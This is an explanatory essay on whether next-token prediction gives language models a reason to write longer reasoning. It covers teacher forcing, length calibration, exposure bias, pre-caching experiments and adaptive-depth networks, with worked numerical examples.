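# Does next-token prediction give a language model any reason to think longer, and do its reasoning tokens cause its answers?

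## What does a language model do when it writes a token, and what does its training reward?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network only to predict each next token in an enormous body of existing text. To write with the trained network, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Since 2024 developers have also released models that write out a passage of working before they answer. Researchers call this passage a reasoning trace or a chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens.

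Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction gives a model any reason to work longer on a harder problem. Many argue that it doesn't, so the habit must come from the training data or from some later kind of training. Researchers also disagree about whether the reasoning tokens help produce the answer or only accompany one that the network has already reached. Both disputes depend on how a model produces a single token and on what exactly its training scores.

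### One forward pass

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the words "So long and thanks for" through a language model. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two main steps. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and then a small feedforward network transforms each vector separately. No token receives information from the tokens after it.

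At the top of the stack, the network converts the vector above the last token, "for", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add to 1. In the textbook's example, cut down to a vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". The whole computation, from text to probabilities, is one forward pass.

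The network's part ends there, and a separate, simple program chooses the token. It can take the most probable one every time (greedy decoding), but the text then tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. Dividing all the scores by 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and dividing them by 0.1 raises it to .95. If the program draws "all", it appends the token, the network runs again on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now gets .77. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

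A transformer, the standard language model design described above, passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it uses as much computation on the second half of a stock phrase as on the last digit of a difficult sum. Elbayad (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, criticized translation models for this, and Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, start from the same observation about language models. Even the popular mixture-of-experts design, which routes different tokens to different sub-networks, keeps computation per token roughly constant.

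The thousandth token does take somewhat more computation than the tenth, because attention compares each token with the tokens before it. This increase depends on the length of the preceding text, not on the token's difficulty. The total work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, so halving the number of tokens cuts it to a quarter, as Raposo and colleagues calculate. Some designs limit this growth. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in which three of every four layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens.

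### The next-token loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For next-token prediction that number is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

where x_t is the token that actually stands at position t of the training text, and p is the probability that the network gave it after all the tokens before it. Only the true token's probability enters the sum. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a token that the network predicted with certainty adds nothing, and the less probable the network thought the true token, the more it adds.

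Suppose the training text continues "So long and thanks for" with the three tokens "all the fish". The network's probabilities for "all" and "the" come from the textbook's example, and its probability of .90 for "fish" is chosen for illustration.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | .44 | 0.82 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | .77 | 0.26 |
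| So long and thanks for all the | fish | .90 | 0.11 |
| | | Total | 1.19 |

The loss on these three tokens is 1.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Gradient descent, an optimisation procedure, then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced this loss, and repeats the step over trillions of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin average the loss over the tokens instead of summing it as the formula above does, which changes only the scale for texts of equal length.

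Halving the probability of a true token always adds 0.69 nats to the loss, whether the token is "the" or the digit on which a whole proof depends. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The probability of the whole phrase is .44 × .77 × .90, or about .305, and −log .305 is again 1.19. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this equivalence the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, a perfect next-token predictor could represent any distribution over texts, including the distribution of careful solutions to hard problems. The paper goes on to argue that training may not find such a predictor.

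During training, the network always receives the true preceding text and never its own output, which researchers call teacher forcing. In the left-hand column of the table, for example, the network predicts "the" after text that contains "all", because the training text contains "all", even though the network gave that word a probability below one half and a draw might well have produced "your". Teacher forcing makes training on this scale practical, since the whole text is available in advance and the network can make its predictions for all positions in parallel.

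In training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its input, including any mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish these two situations because people use "next-token prediction" for both. They illustrate the second with the familiar worry that errors add up. If a model gets 1 percent of tokens wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 percent. This calculation assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, but they point out that a procedure that notices errors and backs up could still get a good answer from the same model.

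### The stages of training

Developers train a modern reasoning model in several stages, and Olmo 3's are documented fully enough to serve as an example. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training then uses the same loss on 100 billion tokens from a different mix of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-like text. After further training on long documents, the result is still a base model, meaning one that has learned only by predicting the next token.

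A base model in this sense may still have been trained on a lot of worked reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues put thinking traces into the mid-training data to prepare the model for later training. So a base model that checks its own work did not necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text. For most models with downloadable weights, nobody outside the developer can check for such traces, because the developer has not released the training data.

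The developer then fine-tunes the model on example questions, training it to reproduce the written-out reasoning and answer for each. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the objective for a question x as maximising Σ log p(t_i | x, t_1 … t_(i−1)) over the tokens t_i of an expert's trace and answer. This is the next-token loss with the sign reversed, and teacher forcing applies as before.

A trace for the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20?" might read like this, adapted from an example by Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*:

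> Which numbers below 20 are prime? 2, 3, 5 and 7. 9 is 3 × 3, so leave it out. Then 11, 13, 17 and 19. Running total: 2 + 3 = 5, then 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77.

After the trace, the model writes its answer, 77. In fine-tuning, every token of this text counts towards the loss, the words "so leave it out" as much as the final number.

Outcome-reward training works differently. The developer gives the model the question alone, and the model samples its own trace z and then its own answer y. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one, y*. If it finds 77 the reward R is 1, and otherwise 0. The objective is to maximise the average reward,

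J = E[R(y, y*)], with z sampled from p(z | x) and y from p(y | x, z),

and the training procedure makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. No expert's text appears in it and no true next token exists. A trace that forgets 11, adds badly and lands on 77 by luck earns the full reward, while a flawless trace that slips on the last addition earns nothing.

Real pipelines often differ from this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues add a stage between the fine-tuning and the outcome rewards that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and its second round of fine-tuning used the model's own best outputs. Developers can also skip the fine-tuning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the RL-Zero versions of Olmo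 3 were trained by applying outcome rewards directly to a base model, which is usually called "zero-RL". These models matter for the dispute because they come closest to isolating what the rewards add.

The stages also differ greatly in size. Training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took roughly 56 days on a large cluster, with about 47 spent on the base model and about 9 on everything after it. The developers later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors. Such a model learns by far the most under the next-token loss.

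### Three things that "thinking longer" can mean

People who argue about whether a model "thinks longer" may have quite different kinds of extra computation in mind.

Thinking longer can mean doing more computation within a single pass. An ordinary transformer can't do this, because its designer fixes the number of layers before training starts. Training can change only how the network uses those layers. Some experimental designs do vary the amount of computation per token. Raposo and colleagues let tokens skip layers, and their models matched ordinary ones while using, in some cases, only about half the computation per pass, so many tokens apparently do not need every layer. Other designs run the same layers repeatedly. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that in one such network the median token had settled by the sixth repetition, while about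 10 percent of tokens were still changing at the average depth used in training. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), six repetitions reduced the loss by 5.02 nats on the hardest tenth of tokens and by 0.49 on the easiest tenth. Part of that gap is automatic, since the loss on a token that the network already predicts well cannot fall much further. Still, some tokens evidently benefit from more computation than others, and the standard transformer applies the same number of layers to all of them.

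Thinking longer can also mean writing more tokens before the answer. Each token of reasoning takes another forward pass, so a model with 96 layers that writes 200 tokens of reasoning goes through all its layers 200 more times before it answers. Later passes can take the tokens from earlier passes as input. This raises the model's serial depth, the number of computing steps that can each use the result of the one before. Writing more tokens is the only way an ordinary language model can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

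It can also mean going back over earlier work, by checking a result, finding a mistake, or dropping one approach and trying another. A model needs extra tokens to do this in its trace, but a longer trace doesn't always include it. The trace about the primes is several times longer than the bare answer, yet the model never goes back over an earlier step in it. A separate program can also handle the going back. In the procedure Bachmann and Nagarajan have in mind, an outside program checks the output and restarts the model from an earlier point, while the model predicts next tokens exactly as before.

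### Two questions

What training encourages a model to do is a separate question from what the model's tokens do once it has written them, and each needs its own answer.

Suppose a training set contains long solutions to hard problems and short solutions to easy ones. A model that imitates it well will write long and short solutions in about the same proportions, which is called length calibration. It will do this whether or not the extra tokens help it reach the answer. Conversely, if a user tells a model to work step by step, or a researcher pastes in another model's trace, the added tokens may completely change the answer even though nothing in training led the model to write them unprompted.

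Outcome rewards connect the two questions more closely, because they make a trace more probable when it helps the model reach a correct answer. But they also reinforce a trace that preceded a correct answer the model would have given anyway, since the reward depends only on the answer. The two questions therefore need different evidence. Researchers study what training encourages by varying the data or the objective and comparing the resulting models. To find out what the tokens do, they alter a trained model's trace, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

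## Why would next-token prediction give a model no reason to think longer?

Training gives a model a "reason" to work longer only if doing so would lower the loss, and the argument is that it wouldn't. Andrej Karpathy (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, put this as a joke in a talk at a Microsoft conference. "LLMs don't want to succeed," he said. "They want to imitate." The argument doesn't depend on what a model wants.

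### The premises

The argument rests on four claims:

1. The loss scores tokens that somebody else wrote.
2. The model never chooses its own context during training, so no gradient makes a token more probable because it would help with later ones.
3. The loss counts the final answer no more than any other token.
4. Published text mostly leaves out its authors' drafts and dead ends.

Suppose the training text contains the question about the sum of the primes below 20, followed immediately by "77". The network might be far more likely to find 77 if it first wrote out the primes, but training gives it no chance to do so. It has to predict the next token in the text, "77". If it puts most of its probability on "Which", the first word of a worked solution, its loss goes up.

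Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text instead of its own output, so its choice of an early token can't affect the later ones. The gradient that makes a worked solution more or less probable therefore carries no information about whether worked solutions end in correct answers. This applies only to the choice of tokens. Training can still shape the vectors at earlier positions to help with later predictions, because later positions attend to those vectors and gradients flow back into them.

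Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, attributes the problem to the lack of a goal. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models are about "mimicking people" and not about "figuring out what to do", and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that imitation is itself a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which "the episode is a token long".

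Patel's comparison is close to exact. Suppose the network samples a token to which it assigned probability p, and receives a reward of 1/p if the token matches the true one and zero otherwise. The average update then equals the next-token gradient. Every position therefore has a correct answer, the true next token. But each episode ends after one token, so a useful intermediate step gets no credit for helping with anything later.

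The loss doesn't favor correct answers either. In Karpathy's example, the training data contain both an expert's solution to a physics question and a student's wrong one. A model trained only to predict text learns to produce both, in proportion to how often each appears.

To show what published text leaves out, Karpathy imagines someone writing the sentence "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska." The writer realizes they don't know the two populations, looks them up, divides 39.2 by 0.74 on a calculator, checks that 53 is plausible, and rewrites a clumsy first wording. The training data contain only the finished sentence. The network has to predict "53" in one forward pass, with the same amount of computation it uses for "is".

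### An example with numbers

Suppose a training set contains many problems of similar difficulty. One solution in ten works the problem out before it gives the answer, and the other nine give the answer alone. After training, the model is right 95 percent of the time when it works a problem out and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.)

At the start of each solution, the model has to predict which kind is coming. If it gives a worked solution the probability q, its average loss from this one choice is

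F(q) = −0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q)

| Share of problems the model works out (q) | Accuracy | F(q), in nats | Extra loss over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 36.5% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 91.8% | 2.70 | 2.38 |

The loss is lowest when the model matches the mix in the data exactly, which makes it right 36.5 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30). Working out 95 percent of the problems would raise its accuracy to almost 92 percent, but would also raise the loss by 2.38 nats on the average document. The slope of F with respect to the network's score for "worked solution" is q − 0.1, so gradient descent would lower q whenever it is above 10 percent, undoing the gain in accuracy.

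The penalty of 2.38 nats is much smaller than the total loss on a document of several hundred tokens, but it still matters because nothing in the loss counteracts it. F does not depend on the two accuracies, 95 and 30 percent, so the best q would still be 10 percent even if working problems out made the model right every time, or wrong every time.

Giving the answer more weight in the loss wouldn't change this. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of .95 after working the problem out and .30 otherwise. Its loss on the answer then averages 1.09 nats per document, and the bare answers account for nearly all of it. Multiplying this part of the loss by a hundred would push the network hard to give better bare answers in a single pass. It would leave q where it was, because in training the model predicts each answer after whatever the author wrote before it. Predicting "worked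 solution" doesn't turn a bare answer into a worked one. (In a real network the same weights serve both predictions, so training on one may disturb the other, but nothing makes the disturbance favor longer solutions.)

### Length calibration in practice

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in small transformers trained from scratch. The input was a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the task was to give their product. A fraction p of the training sequences included every running product, and the rest included only the final product. The models soon learned the long form, in which each step is one easy multiplication. They never learned to give the final product directly, even after 50,000 training steps on 256 sequences each.

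When sampled, the trained models produced long solutions with probability p, the same as the share of long solutions in the training data. They got the long solutions right and guessed on the short ones, so their accuracy was (p + 1)/2 for every mix tested. If a quarter of the training solutions are long, this comes to 62.5 percent.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, made things worse. When long solutions made up less than about a third of the data, the models always answered immediately and did no better than chance. The threshold is a third rather than a half because a long solution always begins with the first number of the input, while a short one, which the model can only guess, matches that number half the time. If p is the share of long solutions in the data, then once the model has written that number, the odds that it is in a long solution are p to (1 −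 p)/2, so it continues when p is above one third. In the invented example, where the two kinds of solution presumably begin with different words, greedy decoding would always give the bare answer and be right 30 percent of the time.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried rows of only 11 or 12 numbers. With these, next-token training eventually produced models that generalized well, but it took a long time. This fits the example, in which the loss pushes the model to improve its short answers, not to give long ones more often. The 50-number task is an extreme case because the product is practically impossible to learn from short answers alone. On ordinary problems, the gap between short and long answers is smaller, so a calibrated model gives up less accuracy.

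A length-calibrated model can still take difficulty into account, because it predicts the kind of solution from everything that comes before it, including the question. If authors write out the working for 40 percent of hard problems and 2 percent of easy ones, the loss is lowest when the model does the same. Such a model will write longer solutions to harder problems because the authors did, and only as often as they did.

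The wording of a request matters for the same reason. Karpathy cites experiments in which adding "let's think step by step" to a question helped a lot, and a longer phrase that also mentioned being sure of the right answer helped more. He explains that the longer phrase keeps the model from spreading its probability over low-quality solutions. In the invented example, a phrase followed by a worked solution 95 percent of the time in the data would raise accuracy from 36.5 to almost 92 percent with no further training. So a model can have an ability that its training does not push it to use by default.

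### Why models may not correct their own mistakes

A model that writes long solutions may still fail to correct itself because its own text can contain mistakes that no author would have made, and training never scored it on what to do after them. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

Researchers knew the problem from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car drifting off the road, so a program trained on them does not learn how to steer back when it drifts. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the program drive and asks the expert what they would do in each situation it gets into. This is not possible with trillions of tokens of existing text, because the writers are not available to ask.

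Exposure bias shrinks as a model improves, since a better predictor makes fewer errors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that remains even for a perfect predictor with unlimited data. This problem arises because what a person writes is evidence of what that person knows.

In the paper's example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't state where the prize was before the expert chose. In every record the opened box contains the prize, so the model correctly learns to predict a prize after any choice the expert makes.

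Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and then it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the box opened and o for finding the prize. The model computes

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1,

summing over the two locations, as if the choice revealed the location. The correct calculation is

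P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2,

where do(a) means that the model itself made the choice, so that the choice carries no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in their model picked the best machine 60 percent of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-play runs. An imitator that used the do(a) calculation was playing the best machine most of the time by the end of all three runs. These runs illustrate the effect, but three are too few to measure its size.

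For language models, the hidden variable can be anything the author knew but left out of the text. An author who writes "so x = 7" in a published solution has usually worked it out. When a model samples "so x = 7" by chance, it predicts the next lines as if such an author had written it. Authors seldom recheck such a result on the next line, so the model seldom will.

An obvious mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Suppose half of all authors are careful and get 2 percent of their steps wrong, and the other half are careless and get 30 percent wrong. A well-calibrated model starts out getting 16 percent of its steps wrong. After one visible mistake, the odds are 15 to 1 that the author is careless, and the error rate of the next step rises to 28 percent. The mistake may have been an unlucky draw, and the model can still write careful steps, but it now mostly predicts what a careless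 author would write.

Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information. A mathematical question determines its own answer, so a model that can check "x = 7" against the question within a pass or two doesn't have to assume it is correct. The effect should therefore be strongest on problems that are too hard to check that quickly, where correction would be most useful.

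Karpathy gives an example of a model that could check its work but didn't do so unprompted. Someone asks GPT-4 for a poem that doesn't rhyme, and it writes one that does. When asked whether the poem met the assignment, it replies that it didn't and offers to try again. This is an anecdote about a 2023 model, and developers have since trained models that check their work unprompted. Exposure bias and self-delusion don't rule out learning this habit through next-token training, since some training text shows people noticing and fixing errors.

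### Failing to learn and failing to carry out

An outside program may be able to repair the errors that add up as a model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can also make training itself fail, so that the model never learns to predict accurately. They designed a path-finding task to show this.

The task uses a map in which several arms lead out from one starting point. The text lists the connections in random order, names the start and the goal, and then gives the path between them. If the start is 12, the arms are 12→40→7 and 12→85→33, and the goal is 33, then the path is 12, 85, 33. This path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into 33 and only one leads into 85.

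Under teacher forcing, the model can predict 33 without working backwards. The text already contains 85, so the model only has to look up the connection that starts with 85. The same lookup gives every later point in a longer arm. Only the first step, the choice between 40 and 85, requires looking ahead to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

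Once the network has learned the lookup, it learns nothing more about working backwards from the later points on the path. It has to learn the whole backward procedure from the first step alone, and it gets that step right only if every part of the procedure is correct. If the procedure has l parts and each could be any of C operations, the network is in effect searching through C^l combinations with no sign of partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, learning then takes exponential time.

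The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 examples. The models reached 100 percent accuracy on the training examples. On new maps of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, because they were choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, as they would if they were using the lookup, except on maps with many arms, where training was difficult.

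Two changes to the training support this explanation. First, the researchers reversed the path in the training text, so that the models wrote it from the goal to the start. Even the models trained from scratch could then learn the task. Second, in what the paper calls teacherless training, they replaced the true path in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict all the points without seeing any of them. In most cases this was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training examples. It worked on some of the easier maps, and there the model learned the points nearest the goal first, as we would expect if it had learned to work backwards.

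Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no outside program could get a plan out of a model that failed in this way is a little too strong for their own task. A program could have the model try one arm after another until a path ended at the goal, although the program would then be doing the search and the model would do only the lookup. This would take at most d attempts, and (d + 1)/2 on average.

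The original training text leaves out the working, which is the reversed path. If the text had shown the path backwards before giving the answer, the first step would have been easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their result is compatible with earlier proofs that written steps make such tasks learnable. The models could not have added the working themselves, because in training they always continued from the given text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but don't test, that stories pose the same difficulty, since a writer may have to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict that comes first on the page.

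### Objective, data or procedure?

"Next-token prediction" can mean the loss formula, the text developers apply it to, or the practice of always feeding the model the true text. The four premises differ in which of these they concern.

| Premise | Concerns | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else wrote the tokens | Data | Training on solutions that the model wrote |
| The model never chooses its own context | Procedure | Letting the model write and scoring what follows |
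| The answer counts no more than other tokens | Objective | Scoring the answer alone, or weighting it |
| Published text hides the working | Data | Text that shows the working |

The loss formula matters less than the name of the argument suggests. Tsilivis and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on a language model as a guess-and-check procedure. The model writes several solutions, a program scores them, and training continues with a next-token loss that weights each solution by its score. This loss still contains the term −log p, but the source of the text and its weighting have changed. In the invented example, if the developer kept only the model's correct solutions and trained it on them, the share of worked solutions would rise from 10 to 26 percent in one round (0.095 out of 0.365).

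Ortega and colleagues also keep the logarithm. In their remedy, the model takes its own step, and the loss then scores the probability it had assigned to the step an expert would have taken at that point. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's own steps. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem.

People who blame next-token prediction often object to different things. Sutton objects to the objective, while Bachmann and Nagarajan object to teacher forcing. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that predicting the next word teaches a model *what* the word is but not *why*, and encourages superficial associations such as "Bruce Lee" with "Kung Fu". They propose rewarding the model for reasoning that makes the next word predictable. Their complaint is more about shortcuts than about how long a model thinks.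 It also needs qualifying, because the ordinary loss does reward knowing why a word comes next whenever that improves the prediction.

In his talk, Karpathy mainly blames the data, along with the fixed amount of computation per token. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) and hsu.cy (2025) both quote, he adds that nobody knows what the best reasoning traces look like for a language model, so it "has to find what works for it". Better data may therefore be hard to write. If he is right, hiring people to write out their working would help only up to a point, because a trace that suits a person may skip steps the model needs.

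OpenAI likewise credited reinforcement learning when it released o1, its first reasoning model. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's statement that this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one fails. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't compare o1 with a model that learned from similar traces by imitation. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, forecasts more broadly that "unhobbling" models, or removing limits on how they use the abilities they have, will turn chatbots into agents, but this forecast doesn't depend on any particular claim about the loss.

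The premise about published text is the most open to doubt. Without it, the argument shows only that a model will work as long, and correct itself as often, as the people who wrote its training text did in similar places. Finished articles and textbooks contain little working or self-correction, but forum threads in which people debug a program contain a good deal, and developers such as the Olmo 3 team now deliberately add reasoning traces to the training data. On such text, the next-token loss itself pushes a model toward longer working.

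## Does next-token training reward hidden work inside the network?

The argument so far concerns the tokens a model writes, but a network also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, in the vectors it builds at each layer. Next-token training rewards this hidden work whenever it makes the true next token more probable. Defenders of the objective often have this kind of thinking in mind.

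### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), a well-known writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict 89. If the network guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes, it has a loss of 3.04 nats on the first factor, and if it can factor the number it has no loss, so training rewards the ability to factor.

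The same holds for less artificial text. Scientists write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but the network has to predict the results from the preceding text. It also needs detailed knowledge of a person to predict which slips they will make, even though making them takes no skill.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls the training task "harder than being an actual human". Some readers objected that this compares a task with a level of ability, since humans don't do human tasks perfectly either. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That claim doesn't imply that any particular network will exceed human ability, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't factor large numbers.

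He also points out that people may spend hours or days on a text that GPT-4 has to predict in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". Training therefore rewards fitting more useful computation into those steps, but not writing more tokens. If a model predicted trial divisions after "8633", its loss would go up because the text doesn't contain them.

### How a later token trains earlier computation

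The network can do some of the hidden work for a prediction at earlier positions. In "So long and thanks for all the fish", the vectors above "thanks" help the network predict "for". Through attention, they also affect its predictions of "all", "the" and "fish". To reduce the loss on "fish", training passes gradients back through attention and adjusts how the network computes the vectors above "thanks".

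Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

where ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and θ_i stands for the network's weights as used at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but the notation keeps track of where they act.) The terms with j = i improve the prediction at hand. The terms with j > i train the computation at one position to help with a later prediction. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, but the numbers don't reflect their relative strength. In Pythia-410M, an openly released model, the combined gradient from the j = i terms was consistently the larger of the two during training.

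Earlier researchers had found that the network's vectors at one position contain information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token happens to be useful later too. Only pre-caching would mean that training rewards work done specifically for later tokens.

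To separate the two, they used what they call myopic training, which leaves out the j > i terms. A myopic model can still read the earlier vectors through attention. But training treats those vectors as fixed numbers, so the loss on "fish" no longer changes how the network computes the vectors above "thanks". If the myopic model has a higher loss than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helped the ordinary model.

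They first tried this on a task that they had designed to need preparation. At each position n, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is x_n. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10)).

The easy way to do this is to compute sin(10x_n) as soon as x_n arrives, store it, and add up the stored values at later positions. The value isn't useful at position n, and if the switch is rarely on, it will probably never be used.

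| p | Sine values that no later position needs | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The second column is (1 − p)^10, and the losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing. The ordinary models learned the task even when nine in ten of the stored values were never used. Wu and colleagues could also recover sin(10x_n) from the vectors after the first of the network's two layers, where it should be if the network was computing it in advance.

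The effect was much smaller on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token, and the myopic model reached 3.40. A third model, which couldn't use earlier tokens at all, reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, though it was never trained to prepare for later tokens. Most of what GPT-2 passes forward seems to be information it computed to predict the current token that also helps with later ones.

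The gap depends on the task and the model's size. When Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 design on multiplication instead, the ordinary model correctly multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers 99 percent of the time, and the myopic model 26 percent. The ordinary model also used positions that held only padding zeros, an early sign that filler tokens can be useful. On English text, they compared Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and from 70 million upward the gap grew with size. The Pythia models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's. The 64-token passages also left little room for long-range preparation. Current models are far larger and read far longer texts, so pre-caching may well matter more for them, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

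### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for preparation inside a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had guessed that it would write word by word without much forethought. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that researchers can match to a recognizable concept.)

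An active feature might have no effect on the output, so the researchers suppressed some features and ran the model again. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" without the "rabbit" feature, and in "jaguar" without the feature for words that rhyme with "it". The researchers also inserted features for a word they chose in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

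This is good evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme early and that the choice shaped the line. It's weaker evidence about next-token training, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through later stages of training. It also doesn't settle whether the network was pre-caching, because planning the rhyme could improve its predictions almost immediately. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, so a network that guesses the rhyme can predict those words better too.

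### Networks that can vary their depth

Pre-caching spreads work over more positions, but each position still gets the same number of layers. Some researchers have built networks that can vary this number, allowing a direct test of whether training on the loss leads a network to use more layers for harder tokens.

Alex Graves proposed an early version, Adaptive Computation Time, in 2016. As *Looped World Models* (2026) describes it, a recurrent network decides at each step when to halt. Graves also added an explicit charge to the loss for the extra computation. The prediction loss alone puts no price on computation, so without a charge the network has no reason to stop early. Suppose a network can run its layers up to four times, and each run improves the prediction at least slightly (the numbers are invented):

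| Runs | Easy token: loss | With a charge of 0.05 per run | Hard token: loss | With a charge of 0.05 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

Four runs are best for both tokens without the penalty. Adding the penalty lowers the best number to one for the easy token but leaves it at four for the hard token.

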